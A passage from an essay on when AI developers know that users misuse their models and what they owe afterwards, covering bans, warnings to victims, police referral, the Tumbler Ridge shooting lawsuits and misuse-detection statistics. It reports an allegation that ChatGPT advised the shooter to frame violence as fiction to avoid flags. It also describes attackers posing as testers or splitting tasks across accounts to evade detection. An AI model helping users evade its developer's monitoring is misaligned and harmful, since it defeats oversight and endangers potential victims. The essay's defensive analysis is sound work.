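By her test, a high score based only on an account's country, age and type of payment card is a bare statistic, like the proportion of red cabs, because nothing the user did with the model produced it. A classifier that processes the conversation itself is more like a witness, because its score can result from what the user did, such as asking for help stealing passwords.

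But Thomson's example also limits what such a score can establish. Mrs. Smith's testimony is individualized evidence that a cab caused the accident, because its being a cab explains why it looked like one. It is not individualized evidence that the cab was red, because there is no reason to think its color affected her impression. Similarly, a classifier that reacts to the vocabulary of network intrusion provides causal evidence that a conversation is about intrusion. But a criminal and a hired security tester who type the same words get the same score, because having permission to attack the network doesn't affect it. The score is therefore individualized evidence of the topic but only statistical evidence of wrongdoing.

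A conversation log can fill that gap, because a wrongful project often leaves traces that an innocent one would not. The Bangladeshi producer of fake news wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The consultant in Mali had the warrant requirement removed from the part of his system that wrote intelligence dossiers on phone numbers.

Reviewers also have to interpret logs. Bolinger's *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* cites Frederick Schauer's point that apparently direct evidence relies heavily on generalizations. For example, we infer that a weaving driver is drunk because weaving drivers usually are. A reviewer who concludes that somebody is hiding his nationality for a bad reason reasons the same way. Schauer's point is a good objection to the view that reviewers can avoid relying on statistics. It is a weaker objection to Thomson,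 who asks what caused the evidence and can accept that we need generalizations to interpret it.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher propose testing a belief by asking whether we would still have held it if it had been false. They call this test sensitivity. In their example, a witness who is about 70 percent reliable identifies the bus that caused the damage as the Blue Bus Company's. If the bus had belonged to another company, she would probably have said so. If our only evidence were that the Blue Bus Company runs 70 percent of the local buses, we would have had that evidence whichever company's bus caused the damage.

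A score based on country and payment card fails this test. A content classifier's score passes if the user would otherwise have been asking for recipes, which would not have received that score, but fails if the user would otherwise have been doing authorized security testing, which would have scored much the same. A log usually does better, unless an honest tester would have written everything in it. The attackers in GTG-1002 exploited this by posing as testers. Evidence that they were copying stolen data would pass, provided a tester would have had no reason to copy it.

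Michael Pardo objects that the law should care about safety instead of sensitivity. A belief is safe, roughly, if it could not easily have been false given the evidence. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend their account and question safety's value in this area. For a security team the two tests will often agree, because if an honest tester could easily have produced the same conversation, a belief in misuse is both insensitive and unsafe.

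Even the defenders of sensitivity do not think courts should care about it for its own sake. In *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, Enoch and Fisher argue that it explains our suspicion of statistical evidence without justifying it, and they look for the justification in incentives. Bans also create incentives. People have a reason to change what they ask the model to do if the developer bans them for their requests, but they gain nothing by behaving well if it bans them because of their country and payment card.

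That argument is about how a court should establish facts, but in a question of complicity, the developer's knowledge is itself one of the facts to establish. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper that Enoch co-wrote, sets this second use of "knowledge" aside and leaves open whether philosophers' accounts of knowledge apply to it. So even if courts shouldn't make a fetish of knowledge, we still need to ask whether a developer had it.

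According to Bolinger, Sarah Moss denies that statistical evidence can ground knowledge at all. A natural explanation is that knowing something requires ruling out the realistic alternatives, and a score of 0.9 leaves open that this user is among the one in ten who are innocent. A reviewer with the log can check whether the user is a security tester, a student doing an exercise or a novelist. It is hard to say how many such alternatives the reviewer must rule out, because no log excludes every innocent explanation, and if knowledge required that, no developer could ever know that a user was misusing its model.

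Thomson faces the same difficulty, because she thinks a good enough reason must somehow guarantee the truth of what one believes. Her solution is that the stakes determine what a person may say. If you ask whether there is cold chicken in the icebox, I may say that I know there is, because I put some there this morning. But if my being wrong would cause you some terrible loss, I ought to look before I say so. On her view, the possibility that burglars ate the chicken affects what I may tell you, but it does not show that I lack knowledge.

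A company that publicly names a government invites other governments, and the victims, to rely on its word, so it should be very sure before it does. It may write "likely" or "consistent with" because a mistake would have serious consequences, even if its investigators know who the actor is. Complicity depends on what they know, and the published wording is only indirect evidence of that.

Blame also requires more than a high probability of guilt. In *Statistical resentment*, Enoch and Spectre (2021) imagine learning that 95 percent of your co-workers badmouth each other. That statistic doesn't make it appropriate to resent a particular colleague, but a reliable friend's report about him could. Even if he is guilty, they hold that resentment is fully appropriate only when you have adequate evidence of his guilt. A user's country and payment card are therefore not grounds for resenting him.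 A content score is closer to the friend's report, but only if it detects the wrongdoing itself. A log in which the user explains the fraud is as good as the friend's report.

Enoch and Spectre admit that they have no fully unified theory of such cases, and a developer may reasonably reply that it doesn't need to resent anyone to pause an account and ask questions. Evidence too weak to justify blame may be enough to justify those steps, much as an airport guard can open a suitcase without accusing the passenger.

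Bolinger argues that one can treat a question as settled only if one's confidence is high enough for the decisions that depend on it and resilient, meaning that further evidence is unlikely to change it much. This explains the contrast without supposing that statistics are a defective kind of evidence. A score of 0.9 is not resilient if reading the log for ten minutes could move the estimate to 0.05 or 0.99. Once someone has read the log carefully, more reading will probably change the estimate little. This account seems the most useful for a security team because it makes a flag a reason to look further and explains why looking makes a difference. It also allows that an unusually reliable classifier could settle some questions alone, for instance by matching a file exactly to known malware.

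### When the company knows

This evidence is spread across a company's systems and staff, so one could say the company first knew when an automated system flagged the conversation, when a reviewer read it, or when a manager decided what to do.

In Malaysia, Claude labelled a document as material for political defamation, and the user negotiated milder wording and carried on. Anthropic's records therefore contained a description of the wrongdoing from that moment. But if Anthropic knew of it from this earliest date, simply because the text was in its records, then it would know everything its model had ever written, including the false parts. It is better to say that the company could have found out. How bad it is not to have found out depends on whether it had a reasonable way of bringing such refusals to a reviewer.

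*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes two ways courts attribute people's mental states to companies. Respondeat superior makes a company answer for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs, while senior-officer attribution treats the intent of high-level officials as the company's own. If courts treat knowledge in the same way, the company would know once the reviewer had read the material under the first approach, and once the manager had been briefed under the second. A classifier is neither an employee nor an officer because, as the paper points out, an AI system has no legal personhood. The paper proposes letting courts use a system's predictive processing as a proxy for foresight when tracing responsibility to people. That proposal concerns AI systems that cause harm, but it suggests how a lawyer might use an ignored flag against the company that built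 the classifier.

An American appeals court went further in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank had not filed the required reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and should not escape responsibility by doing so.

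This collective-knowledge doctrine would greatly affect a developer. Suppose a reviewer has read one account's emails to a foreign ministry, a payments clerk has noticed that 40 accounts share a card, and a third employee has received a tip from another company about that card. None of them has talked to the others. On a broad reading of the doctrine, the company already knows that it is serving a hostile cluster.

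Critics object that under the collective knowledge doctrine, a company can be found to have a guilty state of mind that nobody in it had. If three people each know one premise, it doesn't follow that any of them has drawn the conclusion. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected collective knowledge as a basis for proving that a company had knowingly made false claims for government money. The court regarded it as a loose form of constructive knowledge, which treats people as knowing what they should have known. The bank case is also narrower than its most famous passage suggests. The prosecution also had to prove willfulness, and the judges looked for evidence of it in the bank's indifference to its reporting duties.

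For complicity, the critics seem right about knowledge, but the judges in the bank's case had good reason to worry about companies that keep their staff apart. A developer knows that an account is being misused once someone whose job includes acting on such findings has put the evidence together and justifiably concluded that it is. If knowledge also required the manager's decision, a company could delay knowing by postponing a meeting. If the three employees never talk because the company has no sensible procedure for sharing leads, the company's failure should be treated as culpable ignorance.

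### The timing argument

Suppose the investigator has now reached her conclusion about the 40 accounts. It may be tempting to say that the company has turned out to be a knowing contributor to everything the accounts did. That would be a mistake, for the following reasons:

1. Whether a contribution is knowing depends on what the contributor knew when making it.
2. The developer contributes by answering requests, and one can assess each answer separately.
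3. Before discovery, the developer does not know that this account is doing harm.
4. After the developer ends access, it no longer answers the account's requests.

The developer therefore knowingly contributes to an actor's misuse only through the requests it answers between discovering the misuse and the end of access. If an account sends *r* requests a day, the developer discovers its misuse on day *d*, and access ends on day *c*, the developer knowingly answers *r* × (*c* − *d*) requests from that account. The total is the sum over all the accounts.

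Suppose each of the 40 accounts sends 25 requests a day, or 1,000 in all. If the company discovers the accounts on day 80 and closes them on day 90, it has answered 90,000 requests, 10,000 of them knowingly. If it instead closes each account on the day it discovers the misuse, it knowingly answers almost none, however large the operation was. These figures do not measure harm, since one early answer that gets an attacker into a network may matter more than thousands of later ones.

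Premise 2 provides a way to divide up a continuous business, which the minimum standard lacked. It is fair to assess the service to one account separately because the developer can stop answering that account while serving the others, even though it never considers most answers individually. Premise 3 concerns knowledge of harm, so the developer's time to act starts even if the attribution is uncertain or the account turns out to have been stolen.

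The company may still be to blame for the first 80,000 answers, because its ignorance may have been its own fault. For instance, if it left a queue of serious flags unread, it may be that it should have made its discovery on day 20. The last 10,000 answers may also have been justified. Investigators may leave an account open for a few days because closing it would warn the operators and hide the rest of the cluster. The company then contributes knowingly and needs a good justification. It might have one if watching for three days exposes 30 more accounts, but its justification is much weaker if the operators use the account to rob a hospital during that time.

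Some help also continues to have effects after an actor loses access, as it did with the surveillance system in Mali, which was designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. According to the timing argument, Anthropic's earlier assistance did not become knowing assistance when the company later learned about the system. The argument concerns only the help a company gave, so it leaves open whether the company commits a new wrong by doing nothing about the continuing effects.

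Banned actors often come back. After OpenAI banned the accounts of a Philippine marketing company that was mass-producing political comments, technical and behavioral indicators led it to believe that the same actor had tried several times to return. If such an attempt succeeds, the developer knows the actor and may be almost certain that the actor is among its users, but it doesn't know which account to close. In the notation used for the 40 accounts, this is still K(∃x Mx). The answers it gives the new account are therefore not knowing contributions in the argument's sense. But the developer can now search for the actor's habits, instructions and infrastructure, so it will find it harder to claim that it could not have found the new account.

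## What the developer owes after identifying an actor

A developer can close an account, and so stop helping its user, but still have a list of the embassies that the user was attacking. It may well owe those embassies something, partly because it helped the user. A locksmith who discovers that a former pupil is a burglar similarly has more reason to speak up than his neighbors do. The developer also knows of a danger that others don't and can often reduce it with little effort, which would be true even if its model had refused every request.

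How sure the developer must be depends on the step it is considering. Let *p* be the probability that a user is doing harm, *B* the harm that the step would prevent if he is, and *C* the harm that it would do to him if he isn't. On a simple calculation, the step is worth taking when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *B* is nine times *C*, *p* must be above 0.1. If they are equal, *p* must be above 0.5. This explains why the evidence that justifies a ban may not justify a call to the police. But the calculation weighs harm to an innocent user like any other harm, and many people would reject that when the harm is an arrest.

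### Ending access

Once a reviewer has justifiably concluded that an account is doing harm, the developer should close it, whoever is using it, because answering further requests would mean knowingly contributing to the harm. A wrongly banned user loses a tool and perhaps months of saved work, but this is mostly reversible. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), users can appeal and staff review the appeals. If the evidence is weaker, the developer can suspend the account and ask questions.

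Stolen keys are harder to handle because, if the owner's product runs on the key, revoking it may cut off thousands of innocent customers. The developer should still revoke the key if the thief is using it to break into a network, but should tell the owner at once and issue a replacement.

### Leaving an account open to map an operation

OpenAI says it aims to revoke access immediately once it determines that a user has committed a bannable offense. Anthropic reports that it banned the GTG-1002 accounts as it identified them, over ten days. Outsiders can't tell from either statement how long any particular account stayed open after an investigator knew what it was for. They would need to know the date the investigator reached that conclusion and the date of the account's last answered request. Developers could publish both dates without teaching attackers much.

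A short delay in banning accounts can reduce the total help that an operation gets. Suppose investigators have identified ten of its 40 accounts, and each account sends 25 requests a day. If they close the ten now, the operators will change their habits and the other 30 accounts will survive for another 20 days, sending 15,000 requests. If the investigators wait three days, find the rest and close all 40 together, the operation sends only 3,000. But the developer knowingly answers at least 750 of those, and it would knowingly have answered none after an immediate ban. A company that cared only about avoiding knowing help would ban the ten accounts immediately and let the operation get five times as many answers. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the company that waits must justify the help it knowingly gave, and it can do so because waiting reduced the total.

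The figures are only guesses. Investigators can't be sure that a ban would alert the operators, and there may always be one more account to find. Three days is also long enough to steal everything in a database. Waiting puts the people whose data it holds at risk without asking them. A delay seems defensible only if somebody other than the investigator sets a deadline in advance and no identifiable person is likely to suffer serious harm before then. The developer can also watch an account while refusing its most dangerous requests. The operators may not notice, because models already refuse inconsistently.

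None of this helps much with a lone user who writes about killing people, because there is usually no network to map.

### Warning victims, telling other companies and publishing

A warning to a victim doesn't have to mention the user, so the developer needs little certainty about him to send one. If an investigator finds an embassy's passwords in a log, she can tell the embassy to change them. If the user turns out to be a hired security tester, the warning will have wasted an afternoon of the embassy's time but won't have harmed the tester. A developer that bans an attacker therefore has very little excuse for not warning the victim while the stolen passwords still work.

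Individuals are harder to warn. Anthropic could read the messages in which a Claude user tried to recruit people in Syria as informants on Uyghur units. But a warning from an American company about Chinese intelligence might endanger the person who received it, depending on who else looked at the phone. A smeared activist like Mahrang Baloch can already see the smear, but she doesn't know who is behind it, and the developer is usually least sure of that.

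Telling other providers matters because a banned actor can move to a competitor. A tip doesn't need to be certain if the company receiving it investigates for itself, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's tip about Kenya. If companies banned users on each other's word, one mistake could shut an innocent person out of every major model, and he might never learn why. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, makes a similar point about automated reporting in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), recalling how hard it was for innocent people to get off no-fly lists. Companies can limit the harm from mistakes by sharing domain names and malware samples instead of customers' names, and by sending corrections to everyone who received the tip.

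Publishing a report lets the developer reach people it can't identify, such as the readers of a fake news site. Describing the method without naming anyone does almost no harm to a user who was wrongly identified. Naming a person requires near certainty, because a retraction rarely reaches everyone who read the accusation. Reports also tend to appear weeks or months after the ban, too late to replace a direct warning to a victim whose network is exposed now.

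### Referral to the police

Police can visit a house and take away guns, which no developer can do, but they can also badly frighten a family over a teenager's horror story. 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a Hungarian article relaying a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that OpenAI weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause. Leyton-Brown mentions parents who came under suspicion because automated systems reported photographs of their own child in the bath.

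If a mass shooting is a thousand times as bad as a wrongful police visit, and a visit would reliably prevent it, a simple calculation implies that the developer should refer anyone with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of carrying out a shooting. Near that threshold, the developer would refer roughly a thousand harmless people for every attacker. No police force could look into them all properly, so each referral would prevent much less harm than the calculation assumes. The right threshold therefore depends partly on what the police can do with the referrals, and a company can't work that out alone.

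### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

These duties have come before a court in a case about a lone attacker in Tumbler Ridge, a British Columbia town of about 2,400 people. OpenAI does not dispute the main events. In June 2025 its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar. Staff reviewed the account and banned it for violating the usage policy, but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that 27 people were injured.

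Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognizing returning banned users had missed. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

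That second account is awkward for OpenAI because it means the company went on serving, for months, a person it had banned over violent content. In a November court filing described in Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI said that she sent an average of about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 and about three a day from November. Since it had closed her first account in June, the later messages must have come through the second. Unless somebody at OpenAI had connected the accounts, the company did not knowingly contribute through those later answers, and the question is whether somebody should have connected them. British Columbia argues that OpenAI had her name, email address, IP addresses and approximate location for both accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The failure to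 connect the accounts looks careless if those details matched, but much more forgivable if she used a false name and a new address.

The evidence about what happened inside the company in June 2025 is weaker. The *Journal*'s sources said that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, that about a dozen employees debated what to do, and that some of them urged managers to contact the Canadian authorities. The plaintiffs allege that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team recommended a referral, and that leaders vetoed it to protect the company's reputation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports these claims and an allegation that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief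 strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, and no court has tested either version.

*Mother Jones* reported that OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's first account over talk of attacking a famous real mall. According to Global News, the magazine also reported that ChatGPT, through her second account, advised her to avoid another flag by presenting violent scenarios as fiction and leaving out real locations. If that is accurate, ChatGPT was helping her hide from OpenAI's monitoring. British Columbia also blames OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, for telling ChatGPT to assume that users have good intentions.

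OpenAI mainly replies that the case fell below its threshold for referral, which is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It adds that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. (The province counts more than 29,000 messages in the full history, so the two sides are evidently counting differently.) There is also reason to doubt that a referral would have changed anything, because police had already been to her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. A warning from OpenAI might have persuaded them to act differently, or it might only have added to the records they already had.

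Requiring a threat to be imminent before referring a user makes little sense for a company that is about to ban that user. A therapist who decides that a patient is not yet dangerous can reconsider at next week's appointment. OpenAI was closing the account through which it could have seen the danger grow. A developer that bans someone for violence should therefore assume that it will have no later chance to refer them.

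O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under its current rules. In April, Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly apologized that the company had not done so. These statements show that OpenAI now considers its old threshold too high, though neither proves that it broke a legal duty in 2025.

### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

The plaintiffs' best-known precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist notified the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents,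 and about two months later Poddar killed her.

American law does not usually require people to protect others from a third person's violence unless they have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. The court held that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient. If a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to somebody, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The judges recognized that therapy depends on confidentiality but held that confidentiality must give way when a patient endangers others.

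Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, wants the court to apply this reasoning to OpenAI. He argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar, and that the company should therefore have acted on its reviewers' warnings (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law.

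The point about licenses is rather weak by itself, because the court in *Tarasoff* based its reasoning on the relationship between therapist and patient. California courts have also found special relationships in other settings. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court held that universities have one with their students and must protect them from foreseeable violence in class.

OpenAI could argue more strongly that it doesn't have a therapist's relationship with each of its hundreds of millions of users. A therapist has met the patient, knows some of his history and is trained to judge how dangerous he is. This is a strong argument against a duty to assess every user. It is weaker once human reviewers have singled out an account and read it to decide whether to call the police. By then the company knows about that particular user, and the size of its customer base no longer explains why it can't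 attend to her.

The victims pose the greater difficulty for Stacey. Tarasoff was one identifiable woman. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had said he would kill some child in the neighborhood, and within a day he killed one. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because he had threatened nobody in particular. California later passed a statute under which therapists can be liable for failing to protect others only if the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI knew who the dangerous person was, but if it is right that Van Rootselaar never mentioned the school, it did not know whom she would attack, and even a licensed therapist with the same transcripts might have escaped liability.

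None of this settles what OpenAI morally owed. Courts limit the duty to identifiable victims partly because nobody can usefully warn an entire town, but OpenAI could have given the person's name to a single police force instead.

OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment should protect conversations with a chatbot as it does books and video games. That may be a serious defense against the claim that ChatGPT's replies encouraged the attack. It is much less relevant to the claim that OpenAI failed to tell the police, which would stand even if every reply had been faultless.

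### Where the lawsuits stand

The parents of a girl critically wounded in a Canadian school shooting sued OpenAI in March 2026 (The Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026). Other families filed seven suits in April, and teachers, students and a principal sued on September 2. British Columbia and the local school district sued later that month. Sharma (2026) reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that the province's complaint makes eight claims, all under California law, and that no court has ever applied the duty at its center to an AI company. The province also accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting.

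Forty-one suits are now before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in the federal court for the Northern District of California. No judge has ruled on whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning. On November 18 the company asked Corley to dismiss all of the suits. *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) reports that it had already asked her to send them to British Columbia, arguing that the victims, police and mental health providers are there, beyond a California court's power to summon them. The individual plaintiffs reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families with very little. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) adds the province's argument that the chat logs and internal review records are in the United States. On December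 17 Corley is due to hear the motion to send the suits to British Columbia. The outcome matters for the duty to warn because *Tarasoff* does not bind a Canadian court.

OpenAI also asked to keep the conversations secret, and on December 3 Corley largely refused. She found that it had given no specific, compelling reason that outweighed the public's right to see court records. It had cited the police investigation, but the police had not asked her to seal anything, and the province opposed sealing. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she did allow redactions of operational advice on making explosives and other weapons. Under the timetable in Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), the parties must file the complaints with almost all of the redactions removed on December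 8. They have seven days from the order to discuss what to black out in the full logs, and must submit a joint motion 14 days after that. The logs should help to show how specific Van Rootselaar's plans were, but only the company's internal records could show why managers decided against a referral.

OpenAI is resisting disclosure in Canada as well. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies to Van Rootselaar and ordered the company to produce records in September. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order.

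### How OpenAI changed its referrals

By the time of the shooting, OpenAI had loosened its criteria with advice from mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts. O'Leary said a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to consider the risk imminent and credible. The change is sensible, because a person planning a massacre has no reason to tell a chatbot all three. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds.

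Solomon told BetaKit that he had not seen a detailed plan for carrying out these promises (*Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*). In March he asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The request follows from what OpenAI had admitted, because if the company would now refer Van Rootselaar's old account, it may hold others like it.

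On October 30 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) objects that it gave no baseline either, so readers can't tell whether 200 is an increase. They also can't tell how many of the people referred were dangerous, or which countries they lived in. OpenAI plans to begin regular safety reports in early 2027. Those reports would be most useful if they included what the police found when they followed up.

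The law professor Michael Geist argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that governments should press AI companies for openness before they press for more reports to the police. He has a point, since nobody outside a company can judge its threshold for reporting without knowing which users meet it. But publishing statistics would not have told anyone about Van Rootselaar, and it can't replace a referral when reviewers think a particular person may kill.

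### What the law requires developers to report

American law is strictest about child sexual abuse. A federal statute requires online providers that learn of apparent abuse material on their services to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. That is hundreds of times the rate of its referrals to the police over violence, though OpenAI notes that several reports may concern the same user. These cases are easier for reviewers to judge than possible violence, because possessing the material is a crime and reviewers don't have to predict what the user will do.

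Federal law imposes no comparable duty to report a user who seems likely to commit violence. The Stored Communications Act restricts what some providers may disclose about their customers' messages, but it lets them go to the authorities in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Corley held that OpenAI had not shown that the act covers ChatGPT. OpenAI's own privacy policy for Canadian users also allowed, but did not require, it to tell the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, does require large developers to report critical safety incidents. It defines these mainly in terms of catastrophic risks and loss of control over a model, so one user's plan to attack a school would not ordinarily qualify.

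Canada also requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material, and its federal privacy law permits disclosure without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life. After the shooting, debate focused on creating a wider duty. According to The Logic, ministers told OpenAI they would legislate through planned bills on privacy and online harms if it didn't change its practices quickly. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged ministers to include chatbots in the online harms bill. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, said in March that OpenAI would join the province in calling for a national reporting standard.

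The European Union comes closest to imposing a general duty to report. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, a hosting service that suspects somebody has committed, or is likely to commit, a crime threatening a person's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. It is less clear whether this covers private chatbot conversations, because the act defines hosting as storing user-provided information at the user's request. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* under the act covers ChatGPT Search, which doesn't settle whether the article applies to ordinary conversations. The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but only after somebody has been harmed.

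### When the actor is a government

All of these rules assume that the police want to stop the user. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, which it refused to do. The same user had also used it to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI interpreted those reports as evidence of a sustained, well-resourced effort by Chinese law enforcement to suppress dissent, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). If OpenAI had reported this user to his local police, it might have alerted his own colleagues.

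The developer can turn to the victims' government instead. That works reasonably well for a Japanese prime minister or a hacked European ministry, and fairly well for dissidents who have fled to a country willing to protect them. It does nothing for people still living under the government that persecutes them. The developer can try to warn them directly or publish what it knows, but a warning on a dissident's phone may become evidence against him, and the security services may learn from a detailed report which of their methods still work.

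A mistake also does more harm when the referral goes to a rival government. Of the nine accounts that Anthropic tied to the Russia-based drone team, eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. If a developer gave all nine names to a country at war with Russia, it could endanger a freelance programmer because of a customer he barely knew. The developer would do better to pass on the designs and technical traces, which the defenders need, and withhold the names of people whose own accounts show no involvement in the project.

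The developer must be just as careful when the user's own government is the persecutor and the user seems to be the threat. Suppose a classifier flags a man in an authoritarian state who has written angrily about killing the local police chief. A mistaken referral that might lead to a frightening visit in Canada might lead to torture in his country, and a judge might imprison him for his political opinions even if he never meant to hurt anyone. A developer that knows this and sends his name anyway meets every condition Lepora and Goodin set for complicity in what follows.

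Yet the same man may be about to bomb a crowded market, and the people there have as strong a claim to protection as the students in Tumbler Ridge. The developer can sometimes tell the authorities the place and time without revealing who wrote the messages. If that isn't enough to stop the attack, it has to choose between two wrongs, and it should name him only if it is very sure of the plan and has no other way to prevent the deaths. A company that uses a single worldwide threshold for referrals will handle such cases badly, because applying the threshold that protects a school in British Columbia could send many people to prison in another country.

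## Estimating how many misusing accounts remain undetected

A developer can close an account or warn the account's victims only after finding it. The accounts it misses keep getting answers, and nobody can count them directly. The number of bans is a poor guide to how many remain, because bans may rise either when more people misuse the service or when the developer gets better at catching them.

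In a hypothetical example, state-linked operations use 100 of a service's 10 million accounts. The company's detection rate, the share of those 100 that it finds, is 60 percent, so it bans 60 accounts and misses 40. The next year it bans 90. If there were again 100 such accounts, the detection rate rose to 90 percent and 10 accounts went undetected. If the rate stayed at 60 percent, there were 150 such accounts and 60 went undetected. In general, a company that bans *b* accounts at a detection rate of *d* has missed *b* × (1 − *d*)/*d*, which it can't calculate without knowing *d*.

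Faster detection can also create more accounts to ban. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) describes a market of middlemen who sell access to Claude and constantly look to replace blocked accounts. A reseller who replaces each blocked account adds about 12 bans a year if the company takes a month to catch each one, and about 52 if it takes a week.

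### The price of a higher detection rate

The company in the example could find more of the 100 misusing accounts by lowering the score at which its detector flags an account, but it would also flag more of the 9,999,900 innocent accounts.

Suppose that at the original threshold the false positive rate, the share of innocent accounts that the detector wrongly flags, is 0.01 percent. The detector flags 60 guilty accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only 60 of 1,060 flags, or about 5.7 percent, are right. At a lower threshold it finds 90 percent of the guilty accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. It now flags 90 guilty accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, and about 0.9 percent of its flags are right. As a formula, if *π* is the share of all accounts that are guilty and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

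*dπ* / (*dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

Because *π* is only 1 in 100,000, even a tiny false positive rate *f* dominates the result. For half the flags to be correct at the original threshold, *f* would have to be about 0.0006 percent.

Human reviewers can clear most of the innocent accounts, but they take time and make mistakes. At ten minutes per account, review takes about 177 hours at the original threshold and about 1,680 at the lower one, roughly a working year for one person. If the reviewers recognize every guilty account but wrongly confirm one innocent account in a hundred, the company would ban 60 guilty accounts and 10 innocent ones at the original threshold. At the lower threshold it would ban 90 guilty accounts and 100 innocent ones, so most of its bans would be mistakes.

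A better detector would ease this trade-off, but OpenAI said in its October 2025 threat report that a meaningful share of threat activity consists of requests that look innocent by themselves. Some actors also split their work across accounts, which hides the wider pattern. In one Korean-language cluster that OpenAI banned, each account seemed to handle one kind of task, such as configuring a Windows server or converting a browser extension, and many of the requests could have come from an ordinary programmer.

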